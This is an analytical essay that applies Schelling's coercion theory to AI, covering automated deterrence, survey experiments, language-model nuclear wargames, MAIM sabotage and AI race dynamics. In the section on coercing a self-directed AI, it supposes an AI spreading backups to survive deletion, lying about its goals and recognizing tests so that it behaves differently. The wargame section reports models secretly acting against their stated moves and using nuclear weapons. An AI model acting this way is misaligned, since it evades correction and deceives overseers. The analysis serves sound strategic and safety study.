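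Replacing troops abroad with robots would save lives, but it might weaken a state's own threats, because its enemies might doubt that it would fight for the place the robots were guarding. About 7,000 American troops were stationed in West Berlin during the Cold War, far too few to stop the Soviet army. Schelling asks what they could do and answers, "Bluntly, they can die." Their deaths would have made it almost impossible for the United States to stay out of the war, and the Soviet Union knew it. Seven thousand wrecked robots would only be an expensive loss of equipment. Some strategists of Schelling's time had a similar worry about putting all of America's missiles on ships, because an enemy might expect a weaker response to an attack at sea than to one on California.

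Threats may be easier to believe when carrying them out takes little sacrifice. Zegart (2014) challenges the usual view that signals are most credible when they require sacrifice from the sender, and suggests that threats to use drones may coerce better than threats to send troops. A government can keep up a drone campaign for years while losing few of its own soldiers, so its opponent can't simply wait for voters to lose patience. But even a government that cares little about a dispute can make such a threat. Zegart's argument is therefore more convincing when the target is a militia that can't hit back than when it is a nuclear power, which would also want to know what its opponent will risk once the drones are gone.

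### An economy that needs fewer people

Suppose a state has moved most of its production to automated factories scattered across deserts and the sea floor. A nuclear attack on its cities would destroy less of its output than it would today, and robots could rebuild quickly. If the attack destroyed 40 per cent of output, an economy growing by 3 per cent a year would need about 17 years to recover, while one that doubled every two years would need about 18 months. The state's government might therefore fear retaliation less and take greater risks.

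This argument is right about production, but governments fear losing more than production. In Pape's formula for the value of resisting, automation lowers the expected losses from a war only by reducing lost output. It doesn't reduce deaths in the cities. Elected leaders would still answer to the families of the dead, even if none of them worked. People who lived well off an automated economy might also be more reluctant to risk losing it.

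A dictator with advanced AI may have less reason to care about harm to his people, because he would need far fewer of them to work, pay taxes and fight. In 1957 Mao Zedong told Communist leaders in Moscow that if a nuclear war killed half of humanity, the other half would remain and imperialism would be gone. Yet in October 1969, when China's leaders feared a Soviet attack, Mao and most of the others left Beijing. This suggests that a ruler may still fear for his own life even if he says he can accept millions of deaths.

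A state can redirect its threats towards what a rival's rulers value most. In 1980 President Jimmy Carter approved a nuclear strategy that put more emphasis on targeting the Soviet leadership and its means of control, partly because American officials thought Soviet leaders valued these above all. A rival of an automated state could similarly threaten the data centres and power supplies that let the ruler control the machines. The more the state depended on these facilities, the more such a threat would matter, unless they were as widely scattered as the factories.

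Automation could protect a stubborn ruler in another way. Schelling points out that coercing a government may require a change in who holds power. Japan's surrender in 1945 depended partly on shifts of authority inside its government. Schelling thought Hitler could not be coerced but some of his generals could, and they tried to overthrow him and failed. If software did the work of generals and ministers, an enemy would have fewer people to frighten into acting against a ruler like Hitler, which might weaken coercion more than dispersing factories would.

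### Threatening an AI that acts for itself

So far, people have been in charge of the machines. In a 2019 essay, Payne imagines a "Universal Schelling Machine", a military AI that can decide for itself how far to escalate. If two such machines faced each other, he writes, it isn't clear when either would back down, because they don't feel fear or intimidation as people do.

A threat can work on a target that feels no fear. A chess program moves its queen when the queen is attacked, because losing it would make the program less likely to win. Schelling requires only a victim that can feel pain *or* has something to lose. A landmine has no goals and can't change what it does, so nobody can threaten it. An AI that plans to achieve a goal can lose what it needs for those plans, such as chips, electricity, time or people willing to help, and it can fail to achieve the goal.

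Backups would make some threats against such an AI much weaker. If it has copies in ten places and an attacker has an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each, the attacker has about a 35 per cent chance of destroying them all. With fifty copies, the chance falls to about 0.5 per cent. The AI might also not mind losing a particular copy as long as another went on pursuing the same goal, in which case threatening to delete that copy would give it little reason to comply.

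A stored copy can't do anything until it runs on suitable hardware, though, and large data centres are hard to hide. An attacker that couldn't find every copy might still threaten to destroy the chips the copies need. The AI also can't back up everything it cares about. If it wanted to protect a particular person or keep control of a region, copying its own software wouldn't help.

The coercer would have to know what the AI wanted, and the AI might lie about it. A government with its own copy of the AI could test threats on it, which nobody can do with a foreign president, but the copy might recognize the test and behave differently. As with any threat, the coercer would also have to convince the AI that complying would avert the harm.

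An AI's designers could also try to make it ignore threats. Schelling says a threat can't work on someone who can't hear it, understand it or control himself, and that you probably won't threaten such a person. An AI known to ignore threats might therefore receive very few. But this becomes dangerous when both sides have such an AI. Payne compares the situation to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. One driver can win by visibly throwing out the steering wheel, but if both do it, they crash. All of this is speculation, since no government has ever tried to coerce an AI pursuing its own goals.

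### Letting a machine carry out the threat

States have long tried to make their threats look automatic. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the United States sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, "our rockets will fly automatically." His colleagues repeated "automatically" in chorus. A 1949 Norwegian directive ordered officers to mobilize if anyone attacked, even without instructions, and to treat any order to stop as false. Schelling explains that such a threat might work even if carrying it out would also be disastrous for the government making it, as long as the opponent is certain that the government can no longer choose to hold back.

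*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested whether people are more likely to believe a nuclear threat, and give in to it, when a computer would carry it out. British participants imagined that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In one version, Vladimir Putin only warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In another, he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO did so. Some participants read that Putin would make the final decision, and others that a computer would launch automatically when Russia's sensors detected the missiles or aircraft.

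The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the general public. After the vague warning, 35 per cent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored it. After the explicit threats, 56 per cent thought so, and support for using the missiles and aircraft fell from 54 to 45 per cent. On average, participants who read about the computer put the chance of nuclear use about 12 points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. They were also nearly twice as likely to strongly oppose defying Putin (20 per cent compared with 10.9 per cent).

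The second experiment, with about 1,060 people, dropped the blunt statement that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but automation no longer had a statistically clear effect on their willingness to defy the threat. The third experiment, in October 2024, used this milder wording with 117 Members of Parliament, each of whom read all three versions.

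| Members of Parliament | Vague warning | Putin decides | Computer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO defies the threat | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to defying it, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs rated Russia about equally likely to carry out either explicit threat, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The effect is small, about 0.18 points on the scale, and it doesn't appear to come from greater belief in the threat, which was the reason for expecting automation to help.

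The experiments also test only how people respond to threats controlled by a machine, so they don't show whether threats work on machines. Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would have to prove this to its enemies, who might suspect that it had kept a way to switch the system off. The Soviet Union kept its Perimeter system secret, so the system could hardly frighten anyone in a crisis. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, Perimeter also left the final step to an officer in a bunker.

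An automated threat is probably more useful for deterrence than for compellence. Sensors can detect an aircraft that crosses a line, but they can't easily tell whether a government has really stopped supporting a rebel group. Schelling's ideal compellent threat can't be stopped by its maker and ends automatically when the target complies, but he found it hard to think of significant international examples. A more capable AI might judge compliance better than a radar can, but the target could try to deceive it.

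The coercer also takes a serious risk. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and didn't pass it on. An automated system might have launched. Members of the public in the first experiment put the chance of an accidental launch about 13 points higher when a computer was in control. Fear of an accident might make them more willing to give in, but the risk should also worry the government that switches the system on.

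### Nuclear crises between language models

Governments might also use AI to decide how to respond to threats. In *AI Arms and Influence*, a research paper with the same title as his essay, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games in total, with six games between each pair of models and one game for each model against a copy of itself.

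In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its own, and then secretly chose a move that could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to imitate an accident. Twelve of the 21 games had a deadline.

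| Model | Wins against other models, no deadline | Wins against other models, with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

GPT-5.2 had the stronger nuclear force in the games without a deadline, by 57 per cent to 43, but lost every one it played against another model. It announced restraint and acted accordingly, so its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. In games with a deadline, it crossed the nuclear threshold every time and usually won. On the last turn of one game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would stick to conventional weapons because it so often did less than it announced, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign.

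Payne says the losses echo Schelling's distinction between the "power to hurt" and the "power to destroy", and that GPT-5.2 could destroy but refused to hurt. Schelling, however, distinguishes the power to hurt from brute force. For him, the power to hurt includes the power to destroy things people value, and a government has that power even if it is unwilling to use it. In his terms, GPT-5.2 had the power to hurt, but its opponents didn't expect it to use that power.

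Schelling discusses this problem in his next chapter, using an example from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*. A chemist walks past the London police with explosives in his pocket and his hand on the detonator. He explains that having explosives would not be enough to protect him, and that the police leave him alone because they believe he would set them off. GPT-5.2 had the weapons but not a reputation for being willing to use them. Payne's loose paraphrase doesn't affect his result, but the result supports Schelling's argument about credibility, not his distinction between force and coercion.

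Threats mostly failed in these games. Opponents reduced their level of violence after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear moves, which ranged from signalling to actual use. The models sometimes de-escalated, but none chose one of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

### What the games can show about governments

These results are weak evidence about how governments would behave. All three models used nuclear weapons in most of their games, whereas no government has used them in war since 1945. Real leaders also make concessions, as Khrushchev did when he withdrew his missiles from Cuba. Payne cites an earlier study in which language models responded significantly more aggressively than national security experts to the same US–China crisis.

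The rules may have encouraged this. Every game had a winner, including those that reached all-out nuclear war. A leader who expects a rival's surviving missiles to destroy his own country can't see such a war as a way to win. The models had no families or cities to lose. They were also trained on human writing, which includes a great deal about nuclear strategy, so it isn't surprising that their statements about commitment and credibility resemble those of strategists.

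Some of the reasoning came more directly from the instructions. Payne counts the models' statements that the opportunity might not come again as support for power transition theory, which holds that war is more likely when a rising state challenges a declining one. But Claude noted that this was explicit in the scenario. The prompts also described one of the leaders as unpredictable, so it is hard to know how much of Gemini's talk about unpredictability being useful was its own strategy.

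With only 21 games, a few results can make a large difference. In two of GPT-5.2's games with a deadline, it chose a final nuclear warning in one and a large but limited nuclear attack in the other, and an accident turned each into all-out war. Payne concludes that conflict escalated faster when both sides found each other highly credible. Claude's game against itself fits this, ending after seven turns, but GPT-5.2 was just as credible to its copy and their game lasted 40 turns.

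The games are more useful as a test of AI advisers. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The scenarios differed in other ways, as Payne acknowledges, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. But a government that had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have thought it cautious. In a real crisis, an official might tell such an adviser that the government had until Friday to respond, and get much more dangerous advice without realizing why.

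## If one side could simply take what it wants, is there still a bargain to strike?

A government that is certain to win a war still has good reasons not to fight it. Even an easy war is expensive and kills people, and it may wreck whatever the government wanted. Schelling notes in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that when nobody doubts how a contest of strength would end, the stronger side can often skip it and start threatening at once.

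In February 1938, Hitler told the Austrian chancellor, Kurt von Schuschnigg, that he only had to give an order for "all the ridiculous scarecrows on the frontier" to vanish overnight. Schuschnigg gave in and put a Nazi in charge of the police. In April 1940, Germany's envoy to Denmark delivered a list of demands while German troops were crossing the border, and the Danish government accepted them within hours. Germany could have overrun Denmark anyway, but the agreement gave it a local government to keep the country running, as it later got in France.

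The ability to take something therefore strengthens threats, as Sechser and Fuhrmann also argue. If superhuman AI let a state defeat any army, the state might fight very little, because most governments would rather settle on its terms. Strong rulers have also found ways to make threats easier to carry out. Caesar kept several hundred hostages from the tribes of Gaul he trusted least, so that he could threaten those tribes without sending an expedition. A state that had secretly gained control of a weaker country's power grid could threaten that country in a similar way.

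### Why weak states refuse

Schuschnigg's concession gained Austria one month. German troops invaded that March, after he tried to hold a referendum on independence. A government that gives in to a much stronger one can't stop it from demanding more later, which may be why strong states' threats fail so often.

Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, argues that weak states resist partly to look tough, so that they will face fewer demands later. A strong challenger could make up for this by asking for less or offering something in return, but it can easily underestimate how much the target values its reputation, and so offer too little. His example is the 1939 crisis between Finland and the Soviet Union. The Soviet government wanted land near Leningrad and a naval base, and offered Finland a larger but emptier area in exchange. Finland refused, lost the war that followed, and gave up more land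 than the Soviet Union had first demanded, but stayed independent. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet bases that same autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed all three in 1940.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, explain such refusals more simply. If a target expects further demands whatever it does, it gains nothing by giving in, so it holds on to what it has for as long as it can. In the 1990s Iraq's Tariq Aziz complained to UN weapons inspectors that the United States might attack whether or not Iraq complied. In this account, a state's power makes its threats easier to believe but its promise to stop harder to believe.

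They tested this with a survey that asked Americans to imagine a confrontation with China. When China was more powerful, participants found its threats more credible and its assurances less so. A record of restraint made its assurances more credible, and people were readier to accept China's demands when they believed both its threats and its assurances. The public may not respond to an imaginary crisis as a cabinet would to a real one, but the result matches what some governments have said. It also suggests that others would judge a state leading in AI by its past conduct. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 after the United States assured Muammar Gaddafi that it would not seek to overthrow him, but in 2011 American aircraft helped rebels overthrow him.

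### What a deal has to offer

A simple formula, with made-up numbers, shows how AI might change the terms of a bargain between a strong state and a weaker one:

F = sV − C − R

F is what the stronger side gains by using force. V is the value of the prize if the people who live there cooperate, and s is the share of that value the stronger side can get if they don't. C is the cost of fighting, and R is the damage the stronger side expects from retaliation. Suppose V is 100 and C is 10.

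| | s | R | Gain from force (F) | Most that a deal can leave the weaker side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither condition met | 0.2 | 500 | −490 | 100 |
| No retaliation | 0.2 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| No need for cooperation | 0.9 | 500 | −420 | 100 |
| No retaliation and no need for cooperation | 0.9 | 0 | 80 | 20 |

A deal has to offer the stronger side at least as much as it could get by force. In the first and third rows, force would be a disaster for the stronger side, so it would rather do nothing, and the weaker side needn't offer it anything. Automation alone barely changes this, because retaliation would still do the stronger side far more harm than the prize is worth. In the second row, the stronger side can attack safely, but it would gain so little from an uncooperative population that an offer of 10 is enough to prevent an attack. Once it needs neither cooperation nor restraint from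 the other side, it will accept no less than 80.

Even then, there is still a bargain to strike, because cooperation would add 10 to what the machines can produce alone and avoiding war would save another 10, leaving 20 to share. But the weaker side, which used to keep everything, can now keep a fifth at most. If machines could run the place better than its inhabitants do, s would rise above 1. At 1.2, force would yield 110, which is more than the weaker side could offer even by handing over the whole prize.

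The two conditions also affect each other. A disarming attack would probably leave some chance of retaliation. If retaliation would do damage worth 500, a state that can get only 20 from the prize breaks even at a 2 per cent chance of retaliation. A state that can get 90 breaks even at 16 per cent. Automation would therefore make a state willing to run eight times the risk, even if it did not improve the attack.

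The formula leaves out many reasons for restraint. Other countries may arm or form an alliance against a conqueror. Citizens may object to the killing, and leaders may have scruples, as Truman apparently did about preventive war. A state may also want to trade with the weaker country for decades, or to be welcome in other countries. These reasons could easily outweigh a gain of 80. But because the formula treats the state as a single decision-maker, it can also leave out reasons for war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that a ruling faction may choose a war that is bad for the country if winning would help the faction stay in power.

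### The years before the shift

The weaker side fares so badly in the last row that it has a strong reason to prevent the stronger side from ever reaching that position, and it has to act while it can still retaliate.

Powell explains why two sides may be unable to settle a dispute peacefully, even if neither misunderstands the other. Suppose they dispute a territory that yields 100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of its value. The declining state has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war today, so by fighting now it can expect 60 per cent of 80, or 48 a year. By next year, its rival's new weapons will have cut that chance to 20 per cent. The rival could then expect 64 a year from fighting and would accept no less in a settlement, leaving the declining state with 36. Even if the declining state could keep the whole 100 for the first year, it would do better to fight now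 if it looks at least six years ahead.

Both would prefer a permanent equal split. It would give each of them 50 a year, whereas war today gives the declining state 48 and the rising one 32. But next year the rising state could get 64 by fighting, so it would have no reason to stick to 50, and the declining state knows this. Powell calls this a commitment problem. If governments are patient enough, the declining state attacks in this model when

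Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the fall in its chance of winning and d is the fraction of the territory's value that war would destroy. Here Δ is 0.4 and d is 0.2, so the left side is 0.32 and the declining state attacks. If its chance fell only from 60 to 40 per cent, the left side would be 0.16 and it would wait. Gradual changes in power are therefore much less dangerous than sudden ones.

More information doesn't necessarily make war less likely. Powell points out that Britain kept making concessions to Hitler while it was unsure how much he wanted, and fought after it had become fairly sure that it couldn't satisfy him. Better intelligence about an AI leader's plans could likewise make a rival more likely to attack if it confirmed the rival's fears.

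The condition can't hold if war would destroy half or more of what is at stake, because Δ, the fall in the chance of winning, can't exceed 1. An all-out nuclear war would destroy at least that much, so on this model no government would start one to prevent a shift in power, however fast. It would look for a smaller attack on the AI project itself and hope that the fighting stayed small.

*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) presents a model in which shifts in power never cause war if states can negotiate over the sources of their power. The rising state can accept a demilitarized zone or abandon an arms programme, so that it never becomes strong enough to break its word. With AI, it might accept a limit on chips or on training new models. It would give up more this way than by demilitarizing a strip of land, because its civilian economy uses the same chips. Its rival would also need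 some way to check that it was keeping to the limit.

### Threatening to sabotage the leader

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the incentive to attack early as a deterrent, in a system they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction". Under MAIM, any state that tries to get sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project first. They think states are already in this position, because an AI project is much easier to sabotage than to protect. Insiders could corrupt its training data and hackers could attack its cooling or power supply. If that failed, a rival could fire missiles at the data centres. Building a data centre deep underground might take three to five times as long, and the project would still be exposed to hackers and insiders.

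In Schelling's terms, threatening this sabotage is coercion. It is a threat of denial, since it is meant to convince the leading state that its project will fail. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention threats against assets unrelated to AI, which would be punishment. They expect states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would be compellence. Carrying out the sabotage is brute force, because a wrecked data centre stops working whatever its owner decides. It may also be coercive if the owner sees it as a warning that the next data centre will be wrecked too.

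Sabotage might succeed as brute force and still fail as a threat. Hendrycks and colleagues favour cyberattacks that leave few traces, and they note that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide an attack. But a government that blames a failed run on bad luck has no reason to give up. It will fix the fault and try again, so the saboteur will have to succeed every time.

Deterrence also requires a line that both sides can recognize. Hendrycks and colleagues would have states tolerate their rivals' ordinary AI services and sabotage only "destabilizing" projects. They suggest that AI inspectors could examine a data centre and report whether it was complying, without revealing its secrets. But if Delaney is right that no particular level of capability makes a country supreme, it's hard to say what the inspectors should look for. A rival may then wait too long for clear evidence, or act early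 and start a war over a system that would never have threatened it.

The leader can retaliate too, and an attack on its data centres might escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree in advance on how serious each kind of attack is, and to build data centres far from cities. These steps would help, but they can't guarantee that a nuclear-armed government will treat a missile strike on its territory as limited. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that experts disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is, and place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of the range. If such attacks are unlikely, the threat of them is a weak deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues also don't intend the standoff to last for decades.

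### The case against racing

A leader could avoid this danger by not trying to get so far ahead. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that anyone who thinks superintelligence is worth racing for should also expect the race to be extremely dangerous. People want the United States to win the race because they think superintelligence would overpower every other military, including nuclear forces. If China believes this too, it has a strong reason to attack the American project before it succeeds.

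Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. China might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no need to. The United States might hide its progress, but projects that need huge amounts of power and equipment are hard to hide. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, but the race would then have to be so close that neither side could risk slowing down for safety. Spying is a further problem, because the United States won't keep its lead if China can steal the technology, and China has more reason to attack if it can't.

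They also argue that the winner might lose control of its AI, or that the few people in charge of the AI might take over the country. They therefore think each state would prefer that nobody raced, and would race only if it expected the other to. They call this a trust dilemma and illustrate it with a table of payoffs. Two entries in the table seem to be swapped, because as printed a state does better to hold back even if its rival races. The payoffs would match their description if each state got 10 when both hold back, 1 when both race, 2 when it races alone, and 0 when only its rival races.

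With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. The result depends heavily on how much a state would gain by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, a state should hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. If it were worth 12, racing would be better whatever the rival did. Katzke and Futerman give reasons to think the true value is low, but a government confident of controlling its AI might disagree, and its rival can't be sure what that government believes.

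Fear can also stop two states from holding back, even when both would prefer to. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it regards the two outcomes as equally bad, it will go ahead. Katzke and Futerman propose an agreement that each side can verify. They think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, and inspections have worked in the past when that kind of distinction was easy to make. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, expect states to break any treaty not backed by a threat of force.

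### Promises from a state that needs no consent

If one state is going to pull ahead anyway, it could try to convince its rivals that it won't destroy them. Patell and Guest define "trampling" as using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten a country's survival, and they look for ways the United States could credibly promise not to do it. One problem they identify is that a state's present behaviour is poor evidence of what it will do when it is far more powerful. Another is that its leaders and their aims may change, so even a sincere promise may not last.

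Spending money now to show good intentions doesn't solve either problem. In Patell and Guest's model, an aggressive state would pay as well, because it has even more to gain from avoiding an early attack. A penalty for breaking the promise works better, but it has to be at least as large as the gain from breaking it. If a deal gives the leading state 50 when it could get 80 by force, the penalty must be at least 30. If AI later makes everything in dispute ten times more valuable, the gain from breaking the deal will be 300, and a penalty of 30 will be too small to deter it.

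A bad reputation is unlikely to be a large enough penalty. American voters might not punish a president who broke a promise to an enemy and made the country richer by doing so. Other countries might no longer be able to punish the United States at all. Patell and Guest therefore consider several stronger arrangements, most of which they describe as speculative:

- The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could destroy them. But a state that could overwhelm its rival might be able to seize the chips at the same moment.
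- It could build weapons that work only in defence, such as missiles that disable themselves when they enter a rival's airspace. The rival would have to be sure that nobody could remove the lock, and that there were no other weapons without one.
- It could install a system that cuts the power to its own military data centres if sensors detect that it has struck first. An enemy might fool the sensors.
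- It could build AI that refuses to help with such an attack. Nobody yet knows how to make AI refuse reliably, and the AI might still help design a successor that wouldn't refuse.

Patell and Guest cite the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as a precedent for the automatic penalty. If a participant complained that Iran had broken its commitments, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The sanctions returned in September 2025, although Iran, Russia and China disputed that this was legal. But Iran was a much weaker state, with no veto in the Security Council and no way to force other countries to trade with it. A state strong enough to overpower its rivals would have more reason to escape a penalty and more means to do so.

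Some of the proposals need no new technology. Congress could demand a say before any first strike, and tighten the rules that let a president keep covert operations secret. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. These measures would make an attack slower and more embarrassing to order, though a later government could reverse them. Some might also backfire, since new rules for AI-designed weapons could lead a rival to think such weapons are close.

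A promise can't bind a state that has nothing to lose by breaking it. Once the leader no longer fears retaliation, most of the stronger arrangements work by giving it something else to lose, or by keeping it from becoming strong enough to attack safely. If the leader can escape these constraints too, its rivals have to rely on the leader's own people and institutions to restrain it, or on machines that refuse its orders.

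Its rivals may not need certainty, though. Suppose China thinks there is an even chance that a decisive advantage is possible, an even chance that the United States will get one if it is, and an even chance that the United States would then use it to destroy China. China's overall risk of being destroyed this way is then 12.5 per cent. Measures that halved the last of those three estimates would lower the overall risk to about 6 per cent, and China might then see attacking American data centres as the greater risk. The reassurance also only has to last until China catches up or finds another way to protect itself.

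The United States would have to accept most of these limits before it had the advantage, while China could still attack. It would be giving up options without yet knowing their value, to calm a rival that might never have attacked. If it waited until the advantage was certain, it would have much less reason to accept any limits.
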